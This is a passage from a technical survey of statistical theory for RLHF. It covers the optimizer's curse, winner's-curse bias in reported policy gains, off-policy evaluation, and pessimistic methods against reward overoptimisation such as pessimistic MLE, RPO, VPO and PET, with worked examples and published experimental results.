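Regret appears once the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$. The overstatements in the table come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, and the last column follows from the same normal model. All amounts are in units of $\sigma$.

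| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best | Average overstatement | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

As the gap between the options' true rewards widens, the overstatement falls steadily. Regret rises at first because each mistake loses more reward, then falls because mistakes become rare.

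Learned reward estimates for different responses usually share errors. Smith and Winkler noted that positive correlation reduces the overstatement, because an error that raises every score equally does not change which response scores highest. In a linear reward model, all the scores depend on the same $d$ weights. If the errors in the weights are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every feature vector has length 1, the average overstatement is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$ however many responses there are. This limit is $1.7\sigma$ with three weights, but with 4,096 it is $64\sigma$, which is too large to be useful.

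A policy also chooses separately for every prompt. Each choice adds an upward bias, so averaging over more prompts does not cancel the biases.

The proof also assumes unbiased estimates, but the Bradley-Terry MLE is approximately unbiased only in large samples. With five comparisons per pair, it tends to exaggerate reward gaps even before anyone selects the option with the highest estimate.

### Inflated promises and bad choices

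Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems for companies that test several treatments and deploy the one that did best. They compare the winner's estimate with its own true value, and also with the true value of the best option. The difference between these two errors is the regret:

$$\big[\hat r(\hat k)-r(\hat k)\big]-\big[\hat r(\hat k)-r(k^*)\big]=r(k^*)-r(\hat k).$$

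In the three-response case, B's fitted reward of 1.39 is 0.89 above B's true value and 0.39 above A's true value. The difference between these two gaps is the regret, 0.5. The proof above shows that, with unbiased estimates, the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. Expected regret therefore never exceeds the expected overstatement, though it can be much smaller.

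Someone who only has to choose an option does not need to know how good it is. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate reduces the overestimate of the winner's value without changing the ranking. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every goal. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot, while cross-fitting, which selects a winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, did best when they were similar. For minimising regret, they recommend the plug-in choice, which is the treatment with the highest uncorrected estimate, because it uses all the data to find the winner. If a developer sets aside half the comparisons for checking, the standard errors of the estimates used to choose are 1.4 times as large.

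Choosing the option with the highest estimate is less attractive if some options are measured much less precisely than others. In this case, Smith and Winkler's remedy of replacing each estimate with its posterior mean under a Bayesian prior can change the ranking of the options as well as the value predicted for the chosen one.

### When the same model grades the policy

This bias, often called the winner's curse, matters in practice when people report the estimated value of an optimised policy as if it were a measurement. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for this practice in papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. A keyword search returned 875 papers. A language model screened the abstracts, and the authors read the remaining 111. They found 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise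 a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of these, the reported improvement was a fitted model's prediction, and in 35 it came from the same model used for the optimisation. Nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval, but none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation.

Many of these papers defended their results by saying that the model was accurate or that its estimates were stable across subsamples. Other possible defences are that past decisions were random, that the model family contains the truth, and that the policy was chosen and evaluated on separate samples. Bastani and colleagues built two examples in which such defences are true and the claimed gain is still false.

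**Misspecification.** A decision-maker picks a treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to its maximum at $t=0.99$, then drops to 0 at $t=1$. With unlimited, noiseless data on random treatments, a straight line through the origin explains about 96% of the variance in outcomes. The line is highest at $t=1$, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum but the true outcome is 0, so both the overstatement and the regret are almost as large as they can be. A second sample would give the same line, so splitting the data doesn't help.

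Regularisation can produce these errors even when the model family contains the truth. Suppose refugees go to location A or location B, and a refugee's outcome is $bx$ plus noise at either location, where $x$ is a personal characteristic and $b$ is positive. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so an effect of $x$ at both locations is hard to distinguish from one that exists only at B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, assigns half of $b$ to each. Its predictions at B are correct because the halves add up to $b$, but at A it predicts only $bx/2$. For refugees with negative $x$, this is higher than the $bx$ predicted at B, so the policy sends them to A. The average predicted gain is about $0.2b$, but the true gain and the regret are both zero because every assignment is equally good.

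The regularisation example works only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh A's data. Bastani and colleagues make A rarer as the sample grows and choose the penalty accordingly, so the average prediction error goes to zero but the false gain remains. If A kept a fixed share of the refugees and the penalty faded as the sample grew, the false gain would disappear.

The examples show why each defence fails:

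- Accuracy is an average over past decisions, and the optimised policy makes different ones.
- Stability shows that an error recurs in every sample, which is also true of a systematic error.
- Random assignment prevents hidden differences between the groups. It does not correct the shape of the model, and it can still leave some actions rare.
- Sample splitting makes the noise in the evaluation independent of the noise in the choice. It works for unbiased estimates, such as separate averages for a few treatments, but two models of the same design can share a bias.

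The last point also applies when a developer checks a policy with a second reward model that has the same architecture and was trained on different comparisons of the same kinds of responses.

### The refugee-matching dispute

Bastani and colleagues then tested the problem at a realistic scale. Earlier studies had proposed using a model that predicts employment to assign refugees to cities, and reported gains of 22 to 75%. The simulation follows the American setting of the first such study, from 2018, and uses its published distributions of refugee characteristics and the sizes of its 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between them. Every assignment that fills all locations to capacity therefore gives the same expected employment, so any gain reported in the simulation is false.

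The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. With boosted decision trees, the method of the original 2018 study, the estimated gain was around 60%. Estimates from a penalised logistic regression and a random forest were moderately biased, but the ranking of the three methods changed under other settings. Evaluating the assignments with models fitted to resampled data reduced the false gain for the boosted trees and the random forest, but not for the regression.

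The simulation shows that this way of evaluating can indicate large gains where none exist. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the real programme had no benefit. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who conducted the 2018 study, replied with a test on real outcomes in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They took refugees whom the agency happened to have sent to the location the algorithm would have chosen, and weighted their outcomes to represent everyone. The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 39%. One estimate of the gain from real outcomes was 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and another was 9.6 points (interval −4.5 to 23.6).

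Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not drive the original result. Most of their intervals exclude zero, including those from versions that pool the smallest locations, so some real gain is likely, but the intervals are too wide to show that the model's figure was unbiased. They suggest it might have been, because regularisation can flatten the predicted differences between locations and so make the model understate the gain from a good match. In the ridge example, though, regularisation created a false difference. The direction of its effect depends on the model and the data, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

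### Remedies and what they require

Bansak and colleagues used *inverse probability weighting* (IPW), which evaluates a policy from observed outcomes alone. It keeps the held-out cases in which the past decision matches what the new policy would have done and divides each outcome by the probability of that decision. The result is unbiased under four conditions:

- The evaluator knows the probabilities of past decisions. Estimated probabilities will do if no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome.
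- Every action that the new policy takes had some chance of occurring in the past.
- One person's assignment does not affect another's outcome.
- Nobody used the held-out outcomes to choose the policy.

The price is variance. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. *Augmented* IPW starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched cases to correct them:

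$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p(a_i|x_i)}\big(o_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $a_i$ is the past decision, $p$ its probability and $o_i$ the observed outcome. If the probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased however poor $\hat r$ is, and a good $\hat r$ reduces the variance.

Reweighting is rarely practical for long answers from a language model. If the new policy doubles the probability of each word in a 20-word answer, the weight on that answer is about a million. Unlike a resettlement agency, developers can generate answers from the finished policy and ask people to compare them with answers from the reference policy. The resulting win rate is unbiased if the developer uses those judgements only for evaluation. If the developer instead compares 100 policies on the same judgements and reports the best score, the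 optimizer's curse applies again with $K=100$.

Debiasing methods use the full sample to choose a policy, then subtract an estimate of how much its value is overstated. Some resample the data to see how much a winner's estimated value drops on average, and others calculate how estimation errors interact with the particular optimiser. According to Bastani and colleagues, these methods generally assume that the underlying predictions are unbiased, so they correct for noise but not for bias from misspecification or regularisation. Berman and colleagues add that debiasing can increase the variance of the estimate so much that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its existing product.

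*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three authors, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, changes how the policy is chosen. For each candidate policy, their algorithm estimates the expected gain over the existing policy and the expected result of a later significance test with IPW. It then computes the policies for which neither estimate can be raised without lowering the other, and the user picks one. The policy most likely to pass the test stays close to the existing one, often changing the probabilities of treatments instead of always assigning the treatment with the highest predicted reward. The method needs held-out outcomes and known assignment probabilities, and every treatment must have some chance of being assigned. It suits someone who must prove an improvement, though the chosen policy may have a lower expected reward.

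### Finite prompts and sampled responses

So far the policy has been the exact maximiser of $\hat r$ over the whole distribution of prompts. In practice, training uses a finite set of prompts and a few sampled responses to each, which adds sampling error to the error from the $n$ comparisons. The KL penalty is an average of $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over sampled responses, and a few extreme values can make training unstable, so developers often clip $\ell$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$.

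Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the training objective, as measured on $m$ prompts with $s$ responses each, and the true objective with $r$ and an unclipped penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed in advance, the gap is at most the sum of four terms, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

| Source | Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite prompts | $(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2m)}$ | More prompts |
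| Sampled responses | $(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2ms)}$ | More prompts, or more responses per prompt |
| Reward error | $\mathcal C(\pi)$ times the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on its training distribution | More comparisons, or comparisons closer to the policy's own responses |
| Clipping | $\beta$ times the average amount clipped from $\ell$ | A higher threshold $\tau$ |

The terms for prompts and responses come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can deviate from its mean. Clipping bounds the penalty, so a higher threshold loosens these two terms but reduces the clipping error.

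With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, $2\beta\tau=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the two sampling terms add up to 0.044. Quadrupling the responses per prompt to 16 lowers the sum to 0.037, whereas quadrupling the number of prompts to 40,000 lowers it to 0.022. If compute depends only on the number of responses, the bound for a fixed amount of compute is lowest with one response per prompt. If reading a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, it is lowest with four. For the original sample, the threshold that minimises the bound would clip about the most extreme 4% of log ratios. These recommendations come from Tang and colleagues' worst-case bound, not from the performance of trained models.

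The bound limits the error in a measured objective. It limits regret only through the three-term decomposition, which requires it to hold for both the comparator and the trained policy. The comparator is fixed in advance, but the trained policy depends on the prompts, so its bound needs an extra term. Choosing the best of $M$ saved versions of a policy by their scores on the same prompts adds $\log M$ inside the square roots, much as the optimizer's curse grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$. For a policy trained directly on the prompts, the extra term measures how far training moved from a prior distribution over the network's weights, and it can be large.

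In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of finite prompts by assuming the true reward is known and linear, and the policy family contains the best penalised policy. That policy is optimal for each prompt separately, so it is optimal on any sample of prompts. They prove that if the prompts are numerous and varied enough to involve every feature, training recovers the true parameter exactly, with high probability. If the prompts leave some features uncovered, the regularised regret with $m$ prompts still shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, provided the uncovered part shrinks as prompts are added. Stopping after $T$ steps of gradient ascent adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$.

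With an estimated linear reward, the same argument implies that training recovers $\hat\theta$ instead of $\theta^*$. More prompts and longer training then bring the policy closer to the optimum of $\hat r$, but the errors in $\hat r$ stay the same until the developer collects more comparisons.

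## Poor coverage and pessimistic objectives

The optimizer's curse is worst when the data measure some options much less precisely than others. Suppose a developer must pick one of 100 options from noisy ratings. One option is worth 1, and the average of its 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.1. The other 99 are worth 0, and each has a single rating with a standard error of 1. The highest of those 99 ratings is about 2.5 on average, so the plug-in policy picks the good option in fewer than one dataset in a million, and its regret is practically 1.

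If the developer subtracts three standard errors from every estimate before comparing them, the good option's score falls to about 0.7 and the highest score among the others falls to about −0.5, so the developer picks the good option about 99% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors gives 77%, and subtracting one gives 6%. Scoring options by a low plausible value instead of the point estimate is called *pessimism*. Pessimism changes the choice here only because the options' standard errors differ.

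### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

Theorists measure poor coverage with a concentrability coefficient. Let $\mu(y|x)$ be the probability of a response in the data, and let $e=\hat r-r$ be the error of the estimated reward. The reweighting step behind Tang and colleagues' bound, known as a change of measure, also gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e^2]=\mathbb E_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e^2\right]\le C_\infty(\pi)\,\mathbb E_\mu[e^2],\qquad C_\infty(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

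The estimated value of $\pi$ is therefore wrong by at most $\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi)}$ times the root-mean-square error on the data. The factor $\mathcal C(\pi)$ in their bound averages the same ratio instead of taking its maximum, so it never exceeds $\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi)}$.

In the case above, 100 of the 199 ratings are of the good option. A policy that always picks it has a coefficient of 1.99, while a policy that always picks one of the others has a coefficient of 199. A *single-policy* guarantee needs a small coefficient only for the comparator, which is usually the best policy. An *all-policy* guarantee needs one for every policy that training might produce, so here it is nearly worthless, while the single-policy guarantee is still informative.

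With a linear reward, coverage can be much better than these ratios suggest, because comparisons between some responses reveal the weights of features that other responses share. The matching coefficient for comparisons is

$$\|u(\pi)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},\qquad u(\pi)=\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed reference vector. Comparisons reveal only reward gaps, so the developer has to choose a point from which to measure each policy's reward. A response can have a small coefficient even if nobody ever compared it with anything.

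### A feature that annotators compared only once

Zhu and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and four responses to show that the plug-in policy can fail however large $n$ is. Their responses are abstract vectors, but we can read the first feature as flattery, with a true weight of −1, and the second as a worked example, with a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every response and is there only so that the weights sum to zero.) All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the two flattering answers. The other one compares the flattering answer without an example to the plain answer without one. The best response, the plain answer with an example, never appears in the data.

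| Response | True reward | Fitted reward if flattery wins | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with example | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| Flattering, no example | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| Plain, no example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with example | 0.1 | 0.10 | just under 0.10 |

The table shows the limit of large $n$. The flattering answer wins its single comparison with the plain one with probability 27%. When it wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the weight on flattery, and the estimated weight stops at 1.36 only because the proof limits the length of $\theta$ to 2. The plug-in policy then picks a flattering answer and loses at least 1.0. Further comparisons between the two flattering answers improve the estimate for worked examples but give no information about flattery.

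Zhu and colleagues conclude that expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. Their printed argument covers only $n>500$, but solving for the MLE exactly confirms the claim and raises the lower bound to 0.26. Meanwhile, the average error over the pairs that annotators compared goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The simplest remedy is to ask annotators about flattery more often. With 11 comparisons of that pair instead of one, the chance of ranking it wrongly falls from 27% to about 5%. Pessimism is useful when developers can't collect more data or don't know which comparisons are missing.

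### Pessimistic maximum likelihood, step by step

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm starts from the MLE and the error bound in their Lemma 3.1. Let $f$ be the right-hand side of that bound.

1. Build a confidence set $\Theta$ of all parameters with length at most $B$ that satisfy $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f$. By the lemma, $\Theta$ contains the true parameter $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
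2. Give each policy the lowest value that any parameter in the set assigns to it:
$$\underline V(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta\cdot u(\pi).$$
3. Choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\underline V$.

Where the limit on length plays no part, the minimum has a closed form:

$$\underline V(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot u(\pi)-f\,\|u(\pi)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

This is the estimated value minus a multiple of its uncertainty, as in the case with 100 options. The algorithm averages features over prompts before it computes the uncertainty. If a policy writes longer answers than the reference point on some prompts and shorter ones on others, the effects of an error in the weight on length can cancel out, and the algorithm then does not penalise them. However, the developer can no longer choose the best response for each prompt separately, because the penalty depends on all the prompts.

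In the flattery problem, we set $v$ to the features of the plain answer without an example, which are all zero. A single comparison is compatible with any weight on flattery between −1.46 and 1.36, the whole range the length limit allows. Both flattering answers therefore have very low worst-case values, shown in the last column of the table. The algorithm picks the plain answer without an example until the data show that examples help, then switches to the plain answer with one. With a margin of two standard errors, the switch happens after about 1,600 comparisons, and until then the regret is only 0.1.

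### Why only the comparator's coverage appears

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\|u(\pi^*)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

(The printed theorem absorbs the factor of 2 into its constant.) The proof uses the three-term decomposition of regret with the worst-case value in place of the estimated one. Measuring all true values from $v$ as well, which does not affect regret,

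$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)=\big[V_r(\pi^*)-\underline V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\underline V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\underline V(\hat\pi)-V_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\underline V$. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, since a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. For the first bracket, the true parameter and the parameter that minimises the comparator's value both lie within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so they lie within $2f$ of each other. Bounding this bracket with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality completes the proof.

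For a plug-in policy, bounding the last bracket requires good coverage of whichever policy training produces. Pessimism controls this term without any assumption about the trained policy's coverage, because the worst-case value of the chosen policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than its true value. The developer can therefore also use the worst-case value as a conservative forecast.

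The comparator need not be the best policy. If the data cover the best policy badly and a slightly worse one well, applying the theorem to the slightly worse one still limits the loss. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for separate options. If every option's true value lies within $b_i$ of its estimate, the pessimistic choice has a regret of at most twice the best option's $b_i$. In the opening case the best option's $b_i$ is 0.3, so the regret is at most 0.6, which rules out every worthless option. About 87% of samples contain none of the errors that could invalidate this argument, but the rule succeeds in 99%.

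### No method does better when only the comparator is covered

Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Consider all problems in which the comparator's coefficient is at most $\Lambda$. If $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, then there are features for which every method has a worst-case regret of at least

$$C\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The proof uses $d/3$ equally likely prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, annotators compare the third response with the second most of the time, and with the first in only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of cases. The first response is better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta$, independently for each prompt. Each prompt gets only about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons involving the first response, so no method can reliably tell which of the two is better when $\Delta$ is below roughly $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.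 Every method then guesses wrong on a fixed share of the prompts and loses about $\Delta$ on each.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood matches this rate in $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$, apart from the factor $1/\gamma$. The plug-in policy does not match it, since its regret in the flattery problem never shrinks, even though the best response there has a coefficient of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is close to 1. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proved a similar result for problems with many steps and observed rewards. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, its pessimistic algorithm attains the lower bound up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps, without assuming that the data cover every policy.

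### The reference point can reverse the choice

The theorem holds for any $v$, but a poor choice of $v$ can make the bound uninformative. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. In their flattery problem, every comparison includes the flattering answer without an example, so $v$ would be that answer's feature vector.

When rewards are measured relative to the flattering answer without an example, the plain answers become the uncertain ones, because nobody knows how much better or worse they are than flattery. Their worst-case values are about −1.3, while the reference answer's value is exactly 0. The pessimistic policy therefore always picks a flattering answer, and its regret is at least 1.0 in every sample. The plug-in policy picks a flattering answer in only 27% of large samples. The theorem still holds because the coefficient of the best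 response has grown to about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the improvement from more data.

The lower score for an unfamiliar response reflects uncertainty about its advantage over the reference point. Pessimism therefore protects the developer when the reference point is a good response, but it can keep the policy at a bad one. Methods for large models also depend on the quality of the reference point, because they too measure rewards relative to some baseline.

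### Turning pessimism into an imitation loss

The algorithm above needs a confidence set in a space of known features. For a neural reward model nobody knows how to build one with a guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues themselves offer only heuristics for that case. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set with a price. An adversary may choose any reward in the family, but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

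$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\alpha\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ is sampled from the policy, $y_0$ from a fixed baseline policy, and $L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. The adversary can lower the reward of responses that the data don't cover without increasing $L(r)$ much, but lowering the reward of responses that the data support increases it more.

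Under conditions that allow the maximum and minimum to change places, the policy can be optimised first, for a given reward. Its best penalised value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, as in the closed form for $\pi_\beta$. The adversary's objective then contains

$$-r(x,y_0)+\beta\log Z(x)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)},$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best penalised policy for $r$. The reference policy in the denominator is fixed and drops out. Writing the likelihood in terms of the policy, as DPO does, turns the whole problem into

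$$\min_\pi\Big\{L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(y_0|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

They illustrate the effect with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability minimises DPO's loss, however it divides the probability between the first and the worthless third. With the imitation term added, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the first.

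**The guarantee.** It assumes that the family contains the true reward and that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Coverage enters through

$$C=\sup_r\frac{\mathbb E\big[\text{error of }r\text{ in the gap between comparator and baseline}\big]}{\text{root-mean-square error of }r\text{ in reward gaps on the data}},$$

or zero if this is negative. It is a single-policy coefficient, and the square root of the density ratio between the two distributions of pairs bounds it. For suitable $\alpha$ and for $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the regret against a comparator $\pi$ is at most

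$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)}}{4\sqrt n}+\frac{\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the covering number of the reward family.

The coefficient $C$ is squared here but appears to the first power in Theorem 3.2. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a reward has a root-mean-square error of $z$ on the data. The adversary can gain up to $\alpha Cz$ by lowering the comparator's score, but the fit worsens by at least a multiple of $z^2$. The adversary's net gain is therefore at most a multiple of $\alpha^2C^2$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives a regret of order $\alpha C^2$. A developer who knew $C$ could choose a smaller $\alpha$ and obtain a bound linear in $C$.

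The result is as loose a guide to sample size as Lemma 3.1. With $R=1$, $C=2$ and $\log(N/\delta)$ of only 100, the first term falls below 1, the full range of the reward, after about 179,000 comparisons. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires the objective to behave like a convex function over the reward family. Linear families meet this condition, but networks of a fixed size generally do not, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the trained models.

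Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters, one on comparisons for about 60,000 prompts and the other on a smaller mixed dataset. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each model, and RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% for the first and 54% for the second. Ignoring ties, each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither result alone clearly shows that RPO is better. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, RPO raised the scores from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

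The preferred responses also kept a higher probability during training than under DPO, which Liu, Lu and colleagues interpret as less overoptimisation. But the imitation term raises this probability directly, so the result shows that the term works as intended but not that the answers are better.

### The same objective with a changeable sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrive at nearly the same loss from a different direction. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve if $r$ is the reward. With a fixed dataset, their method (VPO) chooses the reward that minimises

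$$\text{negative log-likelihood of }r+\alpha J^*(r).$$

Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, this favours the one with the lowest $J^*$. Adding a constant to every reward would change $J^*$ without changing the fit, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. Substituting the closed form again gives DPO plus a term that raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is RPO's baseline, the two objectives are the same up to the scaling of $\alpha$.

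With a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, the method favours reward functions under which a policy could score higher, and it pushes the policy away from the calibration responses. Cen and colleagues use this version when the developer can collect new comparisons during training. For linear rewards, they prove guarantees for both versions at the same rates as methods with explicit confidence intervals. They also report better results on summarisation and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

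The flattery problem also affects both methods, because they measure rewards relative to a baseline. Almost all the preferred responses in that dataset are flattering, so a baseline that imitates them favours flattery, and the coefficient of the best response relative to this baseline grows like $\sqrt n$.

### Training the reward model against its own favourites

RPO and VPO build in a KL penalty, since they need the closed form. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that this makes them cautious twice over. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), changes the reward model and leaves the policy for later:

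1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. For a batch of prompts, draw 64 responses from a fixed policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest, a procedure called *best-of-n* sampling. Adjust the reward model to lower the score of that response relative to a reference response, while still fitting the comparisons. Repeat.
3. Train a policy on the adjusted reward model without a KL penalty.

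Adversarial training normally has to retrain the policy whenever the reward changes. The second step avoids this by solving the inner maximisation through sampling. This works because, among all best-of-$n$ policies with the same $n$ and source of responses, the one that selects by $r$ has the highest value under $r$.

Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound with the same form as RPO's but without the KL term. With 60,000 comparisons and a comparator at a KL divergence of 10, that term is only 0.04, so removing it barely improves the bound. The comparators are also limited to best-of-n policies that the data cover.

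The experiments used models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Another language model judged each summary against one written by a person. The table shows the results of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
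| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy collapsed when trained against the ordinary reward model but not against the pessimistic one. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removed many of the errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. With a KL penalty, the ordinary model did almost as well as the pessimistic one, so the results don't show that pessimism beats a KL penalty on this task. PET had a larger advantage in a test on film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. The model that measured success in that test had also produced the preference labels.

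The theorem does not explain the result obtained without a penalty. A best-of-64 policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most 64, so its KL divergence from the policy it samples from is at most $\log 64\approx4.2$. The PPO policy ended at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, far outside the set of policies that the reward model had trained against.

Xu and colleagues also ran RPO, which did worse than plain DPO on both tasks, scoring 34.0 against 38.8 on summaries and 93.5 against 95.0 on reviews. Given this result and the small gains in the original experiments, it is unclear whether the imitation term improves answers in general.

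### When caution picks the wrong option

Pessimism can fail when the opening case is reversed. Suppose 99 worthless options have standard errors of 0.1, and the single option worth 1 has a standard error of 1. The plug-in policy now picks the good option 77% of the time. Subtracting three standard errors from each estimate lowers this to about 3%, and adding three raises it above 99.9%.

Xiao and colleagues show that worst-case analysis gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. They fix the number of observations $n_i$ of each option and let the true values vary. No method can guarantee a regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest $n_i$. The plug-in rule achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. So does any rule that adds or subtracts a moderate multiple of $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ for each option, because the option with the least data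 determines the worst-case regret. If every option has many observations, all these rules pick the best one with high probability, and pessimism is unnecessary.

This result is compatible with the proof that pessimism is optimal and the plug-in policy is not, because the two apply to different sets of problems. Zhu and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the comparator, which excludes the reversed case. Xiao and colleagues allow every assignment of values to options, including those in which the best option has hardly any data.

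They also show that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For two options with normally distributed ratings, a rule that leans towards the first does extremely well when the first is better, and a rule that leans towards the second does extremely well when the second is better. No single rule matches both, and the ratio of any rule's regret to that of the better-suited rule has no upper limit. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the ratio compares two tiny regrets. The proof uses options so far apart that, with 100 observations of each, even the neutral rule picks the worse option in fewer than one in a million samples.

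A better argument for pessimism is that, when there are many options, the data it needs are more likely to be available. Pessimism needs plenty of data on one good option, while optimism needs plenty of data on every option that is worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of the options is well measured and compare their regret bounds for the two rules. With 10 options, five of them well measured, the bound for pessimism is lower in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, each rule has the lower bound half the time. In their simulations, actual regret follows the same pattern as the number of options grows.

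They also propose a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best option's value if the identity of that option were known. By this measure, pessimism stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, while the plug-in and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. The criterion gives most weight to problems in which the best option is easy to measure, so the result supports pessimism when those problems matter most, not in every case.

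Language models usually meet the condition in part. Developers collect comparisons between answers from existing models, so the data include many reasonable answers, but there are far too many possible bad answers to cover. This favours pessimism over optimism. However, the best answers a model could write may also be rare in the data, and then the guarantee is only that the learned policy will compete with the best policy the data cover.

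### What caution costs

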